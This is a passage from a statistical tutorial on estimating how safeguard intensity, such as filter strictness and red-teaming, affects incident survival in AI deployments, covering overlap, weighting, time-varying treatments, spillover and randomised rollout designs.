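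To find the gaps, *An End-to-End Pipeline for Causal ML with Continuous Treatments* (2026) proposes a three-step check. The analyst predicts intensity from context, estimates how actual intensities scatter around the prediction, and calculates the probability that a deployment with a given context has an intensity in a chosen interval. A context fails if this probability is below some tolerance, say 1%. In the running example, low-risk deployments have a 4.7% chance of an intensity between 1.3 and 1.7, so they pass. The check relies on the model's estimates, which are least reliable for rare intensities.

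### The cost of a more detailed log

If staff choose the safeguard intensity using twenty features of a deployment that also affect its risk, analysts need all twenty in the log to remove the confounding. But together those features may predict the intensity almost perfectly, which leaves hardly any similar deployments at different intensities. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that this problem is worse than most analysts realise.

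Their theorem applies to yes-or-no treatments. Suppose half of all deployments have a strict filter and half a loose one, and every deployment had at least a 10% chance of each. The average difference between the two halves is then at most 0.49 standard deviations per feature with 30 uncorrelated features, and at most 0.15 with 300. If an operator finds larger differences, some deployments must have had less than a 10% chance of one of the filters.

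Analysts often trim the log by dropping deployments without overlap, but this can discard most of it. Suppose the recorded features can be used to predict correctly whether the filter is strict or loose for 98% of deployments. By D'Amour and colleagues' formula, at most 20% of deployments (2%/10%) can then have had between a 10% and a 90% chance of a strict filter. Trimming to that range would remove at least 80% of the log, and the estimate would describe only the deployments that staff could have given either filter.

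It helps to leave out features that affect the setting but not the risk, such as the reviewer in the rotation described earlier. But it is hard to know which features have no effect on risk, and leaving out a confounder brings the bias back.

### Extreme weights and what truncation costs

In the running example, intensity has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each risk group. Suppose staff follow the risk group more closely, so that the standard deviation is only 0.25. A low-risk deployment at intensity 1.5 is then four standard deviations above its group's mean instead of two, and its stabilised weight rises from 4.2 to

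0.798 / 0.000535 ≈ 1,490.

A log of 2,000 such deployments would contain about 576 high-risk ones between 1.3 and 1.7, but on average only 0.7 low-risk ones. Half of such logs would contain no low-risk deployments in that window, and the weighted 12-month survival at 1.5 would then be the high-risk group's 59%, rather than the true 77%. If there were one low-risk deployment, at exactly 1.5, it would carry 84% of the weight in the window. The estimate would then be 93% if that deployment had no incident during the year and 9% if it had one.

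Many analysts respond by truncating the weights, replacing any weight above a limit with the limit. A limit of 10 would make the estimate at 1.5 much steadier, but the estimate would settle near 59%. On average, low-risk deployments would make up only about 2% of the weighted total between 1.3 and 1.7, when they should make up half.

*Impact of Near-Positivity Violations on IPTW-Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* (Spreafico, 2025) measured the effect of poor overlap in simulated survival data. The simulated HIV patients may start a drug treatment at regular check-ups, so the treatment is yes-or-no. Patients with low immune-cell counts are more likely to start. In one scenario with 500 patients, about nine in ten would always start treatment if their count was below a threshold, so few patients with low counts were untreated. The true effect of starting treatment on the log odds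 of death in each period was −1.5. The table summarises 1,000 simulated datasets.

| Weights | Average estimate (truth: −1.5) | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not truncated | −1.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Truncated at the 1st and 99th percentiles | −1.24 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Truncated at the 5th and 95th percentiles | −0.27 | 0.47 | 1.32 |

A change of −1.5 in the log odds means 78% lower odds of death, while −0.27 means only 24% lower odds. The harshest truncation therefore hid most of the treatment's benefit, and its small standard error would have made the wrong estimate look precise.

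In the most severe scenarios, untreated patients seemed to survive longer than treated ones, and truncating the weights made this error worse. An operator with similar data would conclude that unfiltered deployments are the safest. Larger samples reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. Truncating at the 1st and 99th percentiles generally beat no truncation when 30% to 50% of patients could be either treated or untreated while in poor health, but no truncation was better when 80% or more could. Spreafico advises analysts to try several truncation limits, check that the stabilised weights average about 1, and consider g-computation or doubly robust methods if they don't.

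### How many incidents a study needs

Even a log with good overlap can contain too few incidents. Hsieh and Lavori (2000), in *Sample-size calculations for the Cox proportional hazards regression model with nonbinary covariates*, derived the number of events that a Cox model needs when the exposure is continuous. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the formula is

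events = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (variance of A × (log hazard ratio)² × (1 − R²)).

The hazard ratio is for one unit of intensity, and R² is the share of the variance in intensity that the recorded context explains. The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Hsieh and Lavori assumed a one-sided test, according to the R Project's documentation for *ssizeEpiCont.default*. A one-sided test needs about a fifth fewer events.

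| Effect of one standard deviation more intensity | Events needed at R² = 0 | At R² = 0.5 | At R² = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard halved | 16 | 33 | 82 |
| Hazard 10% lower | 707 | 1,414 | 3,535 |

Multiplying the variance of A by 1 − R² gives the variance of intensity among deployments with the same context. Poor overlap reduces this variance, which raises the number of incidents needed. In the running example, this variance is 0.25 and the log hazard ratio is −1, so 31 incidents are enough. If the standard deviation within each risk group is halved to 0.25, R² rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the analyst needs 126 incidents, about four times as many.

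Hsieh and Lavori's simulations confirm that censored observations add nothing to the power of the test. Adding 10,000 deployments to a log therefore helps only if some of them have incidents. (They do help to estimate how common incidents are. If 10,000 deployments all get through a year without one, the yearly risk is probably below 0.03%, but we learn nothing about whether the filters are the reason.)

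Severe incidents may be too rare for an analyst to collect this many. Suppose an operator runs 2,000 deployments and one in 1,000 has a severe incident each year. Collecting 82 incidents would take 41 years, and collecting 3,535 would take almost 1,800. Pooling the logs of fifty similar operators would cut the 41 years to less than one, but collecting the 3,535 incidents needed for the smaller effect would still take 35 years. An effective safeguard makes the wait longer because it makes severe incidents rarer.

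### Minor incidents as substitutes

An operator could count minor incidents instead. If they are fifty times as common as severe ones, the same 2,000 deployments produce 100 a year, and the analyst has 82 in about ten months. But a filter that halves minor incidents may not halve severe ones.

A filter would reduce severe incidents by the same proportion as minor ones if every severe incident began as a minor one and the filter acted only on that first step. Suppose one in fifty unauthorised payments by an agent is large enough to be a disaster, and the filter stops large and small payments equally well. Halving unauthorised payments then halves disasters. Rude answers would be a much worse proxy for these disasters, because they don't lead to payments.

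The substitution is also likely to fail if careless users cause most minor incidents and determined attackers cause most severe ones. A filter might stop nearly all the careless users while the attackers rephrase their requests until they get through. The estimate from minor incidents would then be precise but would greatly overstate how much the filter delays severe ones.

The log has too few severe incidents to estimate the effect on them precisely. With five of them and an R² of 0.8, an estimated halving of the hazard would have a 95% interval from a 93% reduction to a more than threefold increase. No published study appears to have tested whether minor incidents are a good guide to severe ones in AI deployments. Until one does, an operator should choose minor incidents that are steps toward the harm it fears, and report the result as an effect on minor incidents.

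### Small changes to the current settings

An operator considering slightly tighter filters doesn't need the whole dose-response curve. A *modified treatment policy* shifts each deployment's intensity by a set amount, instead of giving every deployment the same level. *Efficient Estimation of Modified Treatment Policy Effects* (Hejazi, Díaz and colleagues, 2022) describes additive shifts, such as adding 0.2 to every deployment's intensity, and multiplicative ones, such as raising it by 10%. With a 10% increase, a deployment that screens half of its traffic would screen 55%. One that already screens 95% can't screen 10% more, so it keeps its current setting.

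This question requires much less overlap. To learn what would happen to a low-risk deployment at 0.5 if its intensity rose by 0.2, the analyst needs other low-risk deployments near 0.7, but none near 1.5. For an additive shift of δ, the weight is

r(a − δ, x) / r(a, x).

When the running example has a standard deviation of 0.25, a shift of 0.2 gives a weight of only 3.6 to a deployment two standard deviations above its group's mean. With these weights, a log of 2,000 deployments has about as much information as 1,050 equally weighted ones. A shift of 0.5 would reduce that to the equivalent of 37, so the method works only for small shifts.

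Here the shift of 0.2 raises 12-month survival from 72% to 76%. Survival rises from 58% to 64% in the high-risk group and from 86% to 88% in the low-risk group, so the operator might decide to tighten only the high-risk filters. The estimate can also converge at the usual n^(−1/2) rate, which an estimate of the dose-response curve can't.

However, the operator can't use the result to find the single level that would be best for everyone. It describes a one-off change to the current settings, and the gain could change if staff started assigning intensities differently. Hidden confounding also biases this result, just as it does the curve.

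Even a small shift can take some deployments outside the range that the log covers. Suppose loosening every filter by 0.2 would put a tenth of deployments below the minimum that policy allows, by 0.1 on average. In such cases, Koo and colleagues keep the original question and report bounds on the answer. They assume that the average outcome can't change faster than some limit, such as 50 percentage points of survival per unit of intensity. Average survival in the affected tenth is then known to within 5 points, and overall survival to within half a point. The limit is an assumption, so the analyst should try several values.

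Koo and colleagues applied their method to pesticides and high blood pressure among women in California. Five of the seven pesticide classes had pairwise correlations between 0.70 and 0.88, so a shift in one class alone could create combinations that rarely occurred. For one poorly supported shift, the bounds led to a different conclusion about the risk of high blood pressure than assuming overlap did. Operators who tighten filters, monitoring and access controls together face the same difficulty in estimating the effect of the filters alone.

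### The slope of the curve

The slope of the dose-response curve at intensity 1.5 is the change in survival per unit of intensity at that point. An operator could use it to judge whether tightening filters beyond 1.5 is worthwhile. Estimating it normally requires every kind of context to occur at intensities near 1.5.

Zhang and Chen found a way around this requirement, at the price of a strong assumption. They assume that

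outcome = effect of intensity + effect of context + noise,

so that every context has the same slope at a given intensity. The deployments that did run near 1.5 can then stand in for those that never could. Ordinary weighting still fails. If only half of all deployments had any chance of running near 1.5, it would typically give about half the true slope. Zhang and Chen's bias-corrected estimator averages over the contexts that occur near 1.5, and it leaves out those that are rare there, because they may not occur at all at slightly different intensities. A doubly robust version adds an outcome model.

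They tested the estimators on simulated data in which the dose was always within 0.3 of a value set by the context. The correction removed much of the bias of ordinary weighting, and the 95% intervals from the corrected doubly robust estimator contained the true slope more often than those from the uncorrected one. But a simpler method, which averages the slopes from an outcome model over the contexts found at each dose, was more accurate than either corrected estimator.

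The assumption of equal slopes is false for survival probabilities in the running example:

| Intensity | Low-risk slope | High-risk slope | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 points per unit | 34 points per unit | 23 points per unit |
| 1.5 | 5 points per unit | 31 points per unit | 18 points per unit |

If policy kept all low-risk deployments near 0.5 and all high-risk ones near 1.5, the corrected estimators would give a slope of 13 at 0.5 and 31 at 1.5. The operator would conclude that each further tightening helps more than the last, even though the average benefit is shrinking.

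The logarithm of the time to an incident does satisfy the assumption in this example, because one more unit of intensity multiplies every deployment's time by 2.72. But a one-year log censors most of those times, and Zhang and Chen's estimators require a known outcome for every deployment.

Slopes also require more data than the curve itself. Halving the error in a slope takes about 11 times as many deployments, compared with nearly six times for the curve. When Zhang and Chen estimated how extra hours of training affected later employment for 4,024 people in Job Corps, an American training programme, their 95% intervals included zero at almost every number of hours.

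## Safeguards that change over time and effects that spread

So far we have assumed that the operator sets a deployment's intensity once, at the start, but in practice operators adjust their filters. A near miss, such as a forbidden payment that a clerk catches just before it goes out, often leads them to tighten the filter. The tighter filter prevents some later near misses, and both the filter and the near misses help predict the next incident. Epidemiologists call this *treatment-confounder feedback*.

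### A near miss between two settings

An operator might choose a filter setting in January that affects whether the deployment has a near miss by June. In July, the operator might choose a new setting, partly in response to any near miss. The risk of an incident by December would then depend on the July setting and also on whether there was a near miss, because an attacker who almost succeeded knows which method to refine.

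The table covers 2,000 invented deployments, none of which has an incident before July. A lottery assigns each deployment a loose or strict filter in January. Near misses happen in 60% of deployments with a loose filter and 20% of those with a strict one. In July, 90% of deployments with a near miss get a strict filter, compared with 20% of the others.

| January filter | Near miss by June | July filter | Deployments | Incidents by December |
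|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Yes | Loose | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| Loose | Yes | Strict | 540 | 108 (20%) |
| Loose | No | Loose | 320 | 16 (5%) |
| Loose | No | Strict | 80 | 2 (2.5%) |
| Strict | Yes | Loose | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Strict | Yes | Strict | 180 | 36 (20%) |
| Strict | No | Loose | 640 | 32 (5%) |
| Strict | No | Strict | 160 | 4 (2.5%) |

If every deployment had a loose filter all year, 60% would have a near miss, and 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5% = 26% would have an incident. With a strict filter all year, 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 6% would have an incident.

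A direct comparison makes strict safeguards appear to increase the risk of an incident when they actually reduce it. Of the 380 deployments with loose safeguards all year, 40 had an incident (10.5%), compared with 40 of the 340 with strict safeguards all year (11.8%). Most deployments that stayed loose did so because they had no near miss.

Adjusting for near misses gives a different wrong answer. Among deployments with the same near-miss record, the strict filter halves the risk, and the average risk over all deployments falls from 19% to 9.5%. This estimate leaves out much of the January filter's benefit, which comes from preventing near misses.

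Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000) explain in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* why ordinary regression can't solve this problem. The analyst has to adjust for near misses because they influence the later safeguard setting, but including them in the regression distorts the estimated effect of the earlier setting.

The distortion can appear even if near misses don't cause incidents. *Causal Inference* gives an invented trial of 32,000 HIV patients in which treatment has no effect on a health score that averages 60. Patients treated in both periods score 13.3 points lower than patients never treated, and adjusting for immune-cell counts measured between the periods still leaves a gap of 8 points. Treatment raises the counts, so a patient whose count is low despite treatment probably has worse underlying damage. The earlier example of alerts and determined attackers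 had the same problem.

### Weights that multiply over time

A *marginal structural model* describes how the outcome would depend on the history of settings if context did not influence those settings. Robins and colleagues fit the model by using near misses to calculate weights and leaving near misses out of the final regression.

Of the deployments that started loose, 38% stayed loose, but only 10% of those with a near miss did, compared with 80% of those without. The stabilised weights are therefore 0.38/0.10 = 3.8 for the 60 deployments with a near miss and 0.38/0.80 = 0.475 for the 320 without. The weighted incident rate is

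(24 × 3.8 + 16 × 0.475) / (60 × 3.8 + 320 × 0.475) = 26%,

which is correct. The same calculation for deployments that were strict all year gives 6%.

For a continuous intensity and a time to incident, the method has five steps.

1. Arrange the log with one row per deployment per month.
2. Model each month's intensity twice, once from past intensities alone and once from past intensities and the context recorded so far, including near misses. The density from the fuller model is that month's generalised propensity score.
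3. Divide the first density by the second for each month, and multiply the ratios from launch up to the current month k: w = ∏ f(Aₖ | past intensities) / f(Aₖ | past intensities, context so far).
4. Calculate a similar weight for the chance of still being under observation, and multiply the two weights.
5. Fit a Cox model of incidents on intensity, with each row weighted.

The last step requires choosing which part of the history matters. For a filter, it may be the current setting, while for red-teaming it is more likely to be the total hours so far. The weights can also grow quickly, since a ratio of 1.5 every month compounds to a weight of about 130 after a year. Poor overlap, which Spreafico studied in this same kind of model, is therefore a bigger problem when follow-up is longer.

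*Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) applies the method to 2,178 men with HIV. Of these men, 1,296 started the drug zidovudine and 750 died. Men whose immune-cell counts had fallen were more likely to start the drug, and the drug affected later counts. The table gives the death rate on the drug divided by the rate off it.

| Analysis | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
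|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.55 | 2.95–4.27 |
| Adjusted for health at the start | 2.32 | 1.92–2.81 |
| Ordinary Cox model with current health included | 0.4 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Marginal structural Cox model | 0.74 | 0.57–0.96 |

Adjusting only for health at the start made the drug appear to increase the risk of death. Including current health in an ordinary Cox model made the drug look much more protective than the weighted analysis did, whereas the same kind of adjustment hid part of the filter's benefit in the example above. An operator therefore can't assume that the error will be in a particular direction. The 0.74 estimate could also be wrong, because it depends on the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.

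Weighting fails if a rule fully determines the setting. If policy required a strict filter after every near miss, the only deployments that stayed loose all year would be those without a near miss. The analyst would estimate an incident rate of 5% from them instead of the true 26%, and no weighting could correct this. Robins and colleagues warn against using marginal structural models in such cases. Their example is a study of an industrial chemical, where workers are never exposed while off work.

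### Simulating a plan forward

The *longitudinal g-formula* extends g-computation to several periods. The calculation that gave 26% was a small example, which predicted near misses under a loose filter and then incidents given those near misses. With many months and features, the analyst has to simulate. Lin, McGrath and colleagues (2019) describe free software for this in *gfoRmula*.

The analyst fits one model of how the context changes from month to month and another of the monthly hazard. Each simulated deployment begins with a real deployment's starting context. For each month, the analyst sets the safeguard intensity according to the plan, then uses the first model to draw the next near misses and traffic. To estimate survival under the plan, the analyst multiplies the predicted monthly survival probabilities within each simulated deployment and averages the results across deployments.

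This method can evaluate rules that respond to events, which most operators use. In the example, the rule "start loose and switch to strict after a near miss" gives an incident rate of 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%, compared with 26% for always loose and 6% for always strict.

The drawback is that the analyst has to model everything that changes over time and matters for risk, and errors in early months carry into later ones. Hernán and colleagues add that the fitted models usually contain no single parameter that is zero when treatment has no effect, so it is hard to tell whether the data are compatible with a safeguard that has no effect.

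### Shifting the settings that staff would choose

A *longitudinal modified treatment policy* changes each month's setting relative to what staff would have chosen that month. If a policy adds 0.2 to every filter's intensity, January may have fewer near misses, so staff may choose lower settings in February. The policy adds 0.2 to those lower settings.

*Causal survival analysis under competing risks using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Díaz, Hoffman and Hejazi, 2022) extends this approach to censored times and competing events. One example of a modified treatment policy is to use a coin flip to change half of staff's "loose" choices to "strict". The calculation works backwards from the last time period.

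1. Start with the July choices. After a near miss, staff choose loose 10% of the time, which the policy cuts to 5%, so the predicted incident rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 20% = 21%. Without a near miss, the policy cuts loose choices from 80% to 40%, and the rate is 3.5%.
2. Use these predictions as the outcome for the January choices. The rate is 0.6 × 21% + 0.4 × 3.5% = 14% after a loose January setting and 7% after a strict one.
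3. Average over the January settings under the policy, of which a quarter are loose. This gives 8.75%, compared with 11.5% under current practice.

In a real log, a regression at each step provides the predictions. Díaz and colleagues also combine these regressions with models of intensity and censoring, so the analyst can use machine learning and still get the usual n^(−1/2) convergence rate. They treat a competing event, such as a bot's retirement, as a separate outcome rather than as censoring.

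Like a one-off shift, the policy requires less overlap, as *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) points out for such policies in general. It never sets a loose filter where staff would always choose a strict one, so it still works if a rule demands strict filters after near misses. But Lin and colleagues note that policies depending on what staff would have chosen generally need a stronger assumption about unmeasured confounding.

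### What the log must contain in each period

All three methods need the history of each deployment, not just a summary at the end. In every period, the operator should update the entries recommended earlier for launch, such as the chosen setting and what staff could see. The log for each period should also show:

- near misses, alerts and traffic, and when each figure was last updated
- the date on which any new setting took effect
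- the model version
- whether an incident happened, and when
- whether the deployment was still under observation at the end of the period, and if not, whether the operator retired it or the record simply stopped

If a monthly log shows a near miss and a stricter filter in March, the analyst can't tell whether the near miss came first and prompted the change or came later despite it. Exact dates solve this problem, or at least let the analyst use shorter periods.

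A log of near misses will be incomplete. To remove confounding, though, the analyst mainly needs the near misses that staff knew about, because unknown ones can't have influenced the safeguard setting.

### Why more red-teaming seems to go with longer survival

Deployments that last longer accumulate more red-teaming hours. In a hypothetical example, every deployment gets one red-teaming session at the end of each month until its first incident. The hazard is a constant 0.1 per month, and the sessions don't change it.

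About 55% of deployments get six or more sessions, and these last 16 months on average, compared with 2.7 months for the rest. The number of sessions equals the number of full months a deployment survived. A deployment that reached its sixth session therefore could not have had an incident in its first six months, a period epidemiologists call *immortal time*.

The bias is common in medicine. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, describe research that found 77% lower odds of lung cancer among people who had taken statins for over four years than among people who had taken none. A later analysis compared people at the time they started statins with people who did not start, and found no effect on cancer (hazard ratio 1.02, interval 0.99 to 1.05). In colon cancer research, grouping patients by how long their chemotherapy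 had lasted made a shorter course seem to more than triple the hazard of death. A corrected analysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.96, the same as in a randomised trial.

Immortal time was also the problem with the bots that got a strict filter two months after launch. *Methodological biases in observational hospital studies of COVID-19 treatment effectiveness* describes two common mistakes: counting the time before treatment as treated time, and leaving that time out. To illustrate how large the resulting errors can be, suppose 200 deployments all have a hazard of 0.1. Half are scheduled to get a single session after three months if they have had no incident by then, and the other half never get one. The session has no effect. The table covers all 200 deployments up to their first incident.

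| How the analyst counts the three months before the session | Monthly rate, tested | Monthly rate, untested | Apparent effect of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested time | 0.077 | 0.121 | 37% lower |
| Left out | 0.100 | 0.121 | 18% lower |
| As untested time | 0.100 | 0.100 | None |

Only the last row assigns every month to the correct group. Leaving out the months that tested deployments ran before their session still inflates the untested rate, because it removes those safe months but keeps the deployments that failed before their session in the untested group.

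### Copying the design of a trial

Immortal time can't arise in a well-run randomised trial, where researchers check eligibility, assign treatment and start follow-up at the same moment. *Target trial emulation* means writing down the trial one would have liked to run, then following that design as closely as possible when analysing the log. Researchers can do this in several ways for red-teaming.

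The easiest approach is to fix the dose at the start. If the operator assigned each deployment a schedule at launch, such as one or two sessions a month, the analyst can compare schedules regardless of how many sessions each deployment received. A deployment that fails in its second week then counts as a failure under its assigned schedule.

If there was no schedule, the analyst can let the dose vary with time. At the start of each month, the analyst compares deployments still free of incidents by how many sessions they have had so far, and the outcome is whether they have an incident that month. The deployments compared have to be the same age. Otherwise, those with many sessions will mostly be older, and older deployments tend to be safer because the riskiest have already failed. In the example where every deployment has one session a month, deployments of the same age all have the same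 number of sessions, so the analyst correctly gets no estimate of their effect.

Another option is a series of small trials. For each month, the analyst takes the deployments that have had neither an incident nor a session, and compares those that get their first session that month with those that don't. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* explains that this gives untreated subjects a start date, which they otherwise lack. The analyst then pools the results across months.

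Some plans look identical on launch day, such as "a session every month for six months" and "no sessions for six months". For such plans, Hansford and colleagues recommend making two copies of each deployment and assigning one to each plan. The analyst drops a copy from the analysis when the deployment departs from that copy's plan. An incident in the first two weeks, before any session was due, counts as an incident under both plans. Because staff may add sessions after a near miss, departures are related to risk, and the analyst has to correct for them with weights like those described above.

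These designs don't remove confounding, so the log still has to record why some deployments got more sessions than others.

### When one deployment's safeguard affects another

All the methods so far, including the modified treatment policies of Hejazi and colleagues, rely on the assumption of no spillover between deployments. AI deployments can easily violate it, because many share a model and many face the same attackers.

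Red-teaming can protect deployments that nobody tested. For example, if the hazard is 0.10 per month without testing and repairing the flaws it finds halves the hazard, an operator that tests half its deployments and makes the repairs in the shared model lowers the hazard to 0.05 per month everywhere. Tested and untested deployments then have the same hazard, so comparing them makes red-teaming seem useless.

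Attackers who move between deployments cause the opposite error. Suppose half of all deployments have a strict filter that stops 40% of attacks, and every attacker it stops then succeeds against a loosely filtered deployment.

| Spillover | Hazard with the safeguard | Hazard without it | Apparent reduction | Reduction if all deployments had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs reach every deployment | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0% | 50% |
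| Attackers move to weaker targets | 0.06 | 0.14 | 57% | 40% |

With attackers moving, the average hazard is still 0.10, so the strict filters haven't reduced the overall rate of incidents. If every deployment had a strict filter, attackers would have no weaker deployment to move to, and the hazard would be 0.06 throughout. The 57% figure is still right for a customer with one bot who is deciding whether to tighten its filter while everyone else's stays the same, but not for a provider choosing a setting for all its customers.

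Both spillovers may be present at once, and the comparison alone can't show which is larger.

One remedy is to compare groups that don't affect each other. If repairs spread through a shared model, the unit of analysis becomes the model version, and the dose is the total red-teaming of that version. But 2,000 deployments on eight versions then give only eight doses to compare, and newer versions differ from older ones in much more than their testing. Grouping by provider also accounts for attackers who move between one provider's customers, but not for those who switch to a competitor, and it usually leaves even fewer units.

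A compromise is to keep deployments as the unit of analysis and give each one two doses, its own safeguard intensity and the average intensity of the others in its group. The model can then separate the effect of a deployment's own safeguards from the effect of the others' safeguards. This works only if the averages differ between groups for reasons unrelated to risk, so the number of groups still limits what the analyst can learn.

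### Attackers who adapt and models that change

A curve estimated from last year's log reflects how attackers behaved last year. Attackers may learn to get around a filter, and they have more reason to do so as more operators use it. Suppose a strict filter cuts the hazard by 63% when it is introduced, and its effect on the logarithm of the hazard halves every six months. The cut is then 39% after six months and 22% after a year. It averages about 40% over the first year and about 13% over the second, so an operator who relied on the first year's figure would expect about three times the benefit the filter actually gives in the second year.

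Attackers' adaptation to safeguards is easy to confuse with the drift in hazard ratios that appears when the riskiest deployments fail first. Drift depends on how long deployments have been running, while attackers improve over calendar time. To separate the two, an analyst can compare strict and loose filters among deployments in their first month, separately for each launch date. If the gap between the filters narrows from one launch date to the next, and the kinds of deployments stay the same, drift can't be the reason.

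A model update can suddenly change the curve. For example, an old model might answer 50 of every 100 harmful requests without a filter, and the filter might catch 30 of those 50. A new model might answer only the 10 most cleverly disguised requests, of which the filter catches 2. The same filter at the same setting then prevents 20% of harmful answers instead of 60%. An update could also increase the filter's effect, for example by giving the model tools that make it more dangerous without a filter.

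The analyst should therefore allow the effect of intensity to differ between versions. These separate effects cannot be estimated if the operator tightens every filter on the day of each update, because each version then runs at only one setting.

Frequent updates also limit how far ahead a survival curve can predict. If the provider replaces the model every four months, no deployment spends a full year on one version. A 12-month survival probability then combines the hazards of three versions, and applies next year only if the next three are similar. Estimating a separate curve for each version avoids mixing them but leaves fewer incidents per curve. Detecting the strong effect in the running example takes 31 incidents. A log with 40 has enough, but splitting it across three versions leaves only about 13 for each.

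## Designs that vary intensity independently of risk

Every method so far takes the operator's past choices as given. But the operator also chooses next month's settings, and can make some of those choices in a way that has nothing to do with risk. Setting a filter's strength by lottery creates an instrumental variable that needs no argument about reviewers or vigilance, because the operator knows how the lottery works. (An outage that switches off a filter also changes intensity for reasons unrelated to risk, but it may stop the recording of incidents at the same time.)

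### Randomising the threshold

Suppose a company judges every intensity between 1.5 and 2.0 to be safe for all its bots, and draws each new bot's intensity at random from that range. Every level then has the same mix of low-risk and high-risk bots, so survival among bots near 1.8 estimates S(t; 1.8) with no adjustment for context. In the running example, the analyst would recover the part of the causal curve that rises from 77% to 85%, but nothing below 1.5.

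If the company doesn't want its opening-hours bots to run at 1.5, it can let staff choose the intensity as usual, then flip a coin for each deployment and add 0.5 if the coin lands heads. In the running example, 12-month survival is 71.0% after tails and 80.5% after heads. The 9.5-point gain is the effect of a modified treatment policy that raises every filter by 0.5. Hidden risk can't bias this comparison, because the coin flips are unrelated to anything staff know. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the company needs to follow about 640 deployments for a year, of which about 155 will have an incident.

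The coin flip only ever strengthens a safeguard, which matters ethically. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, explain that it is hard to randomise moderation on social media because content left up for unmoderated users may harm others, and because malicious users could exploit the gaps. The second problem is worst if the operator draws a new setting for every message. With two equally likely settings, an attacker who sends the same request ten times has a 99.9% chance of meeting the weaker one at least once. It is safer to draw one setting per deployment and keep it.

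An operator might defend weakening filters at random where the harm is minor and reversible, such as rude answers, and where nobody knows whether the filter helps. Random weakening would be very hard to defend for an agent that moves money.

Randomising only toward stricter settings also has drawbacks. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter at many thresholds on fixed sets of prompts. Stricter thresholds let fewer harmful prompts through but refused more legitimate requests. The threshold's effect also depended on the kind of harm. For AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the share answered stayed low over a wide range of thresholds. For the unsafe prompts in another collection, XSTest, the share rose substantially as the filter became more permissive, because it gave these prompts lower harmfulness scores. If attackers sent a company prompts like those in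 AdvBench, an experiment limited to stricter settings might find almost no effect. The company still couldn't conclude that it can switch the filter off, because the experiment included no weaker setting.

### Staggered rollouts

Companies often can't tighten every filter on the same day. If a company chooses the order at random, the deployments still waiting serve as a comparison group, and every deployment eventually gets the stronger filter.

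Suppose a third of deployments switch to a strict filter in January, a third in April and a third in July. From January to March, the analyst compares the first wave with the other two. From April to June, the analyst compares the second wave with the third, using only deployments that have not yet had an incident. These remaining deployments are alike because both waves had the same filters until April. The first wave would make a poor comparison group because its strict filter has kept more of its risky deployments free of incidents. Once the third wave switches in July, no loosely filtered deployments remain, so the experiment measures the strict filter's effect over six months at most.

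*Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) gives two assumptions under which such comparisons are unbiased: the timing is random, and there is no *anticipation*, meaning that a change has no effect before it happens. For example, a team that expects a strict filter in July might put off fixing a known weakness in May, which would violate the second assumption. Random timing also lets the analyst test whether a difference could be due to chance, by reshuffling the rollout dates many times and counting how often the reshuffled dates produce a difference as large as the real one.

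Most companies would probably tighten safeguards on their riskiest deployments first. The usual way to compare these deployments with the rest is *difference-in-differences*, which assumes that average outcomes in both groups would have changed by the same amount if safeguards had not been tightened. *Causal Duration Analysis with Diff-in-Diff* (Deaner and Ku, 2024) shows that this assumption generally fails when the outcome is whether an event has happened yet.

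Suppose early adopters have a hazard of 0.10 per month and late adopters 0.02. The early adopters get a strict filter after six months, which halves their hazard.

| Group | Had an incident by month 6 | By month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Early adopters, strict filter from month 6 | 45% | 59% |
| Late adopters, loose filter throughout | 11% | 21% |
| Early adopters, had they kept the loose filter | 45% | 70% |

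The share with an incident rises by 14 percentage points among early adopters and by 10 among late adopters, so the standard method estimates that the filter raises the share by 4 points, when it actually lowers it by nearly 11. In a model that Deaner and Ku use for illustration, the bias is about four times the true effect and gives the estimate the wrong sign.

Their solution is to compare hazards. For each group, the analyst computes

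R = −ln(share with no incident so far),

which equals the hazard added up over time. Among late adopters, R grows by 0.12 in each half of the year, so nothing changed for them at month six. Among early adopters, it grew by 0.60 in the first half. If the ratio of the two groups' hazards would have stayed constant, it would have grown by another 0.60 without the strict filter. The total of 1.20 means that exp(−1.20), or 30%, would have had no incident, which matches the last row of the table.

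The analyst could instead assume that the *difference* between the hazards would have stayed constant. Both assumptions give the right answer here, but they can disagree. Suppose a new attack method doubles every hazard at month six. The strict filter then raises 12-month survival among early adopters by 14 points. Assuming a constant ratio gives the correct estimate, but assuming a constant difference gives only 3 points. With several observations before the change, the analyst can check which assumption held until then. Either assumption may not hold exactly, because losing the riskiest deployments may lower the hazard faster in one group than in the other.

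An analyst who doubts the assumptions can also report how much the estimate changes when they are violated by a given amount. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) does this for both violations at once, including in staggered rollouts, but for ordinary outcomes, not hazards.

### Cut-offs in a risk score

Some companies' logs may already contain useful variation in safeguard intensity. Suppose a company scores each deployment's risk from 0 to 100 at launch and gives a stricter filter to those that score 60 or more. A deployment that scores 60 is hardly riskier than one that scores 59, but it gets a much stricter filter. A *regression discontinuity* design compares deployments just above and just below such a cut-off.

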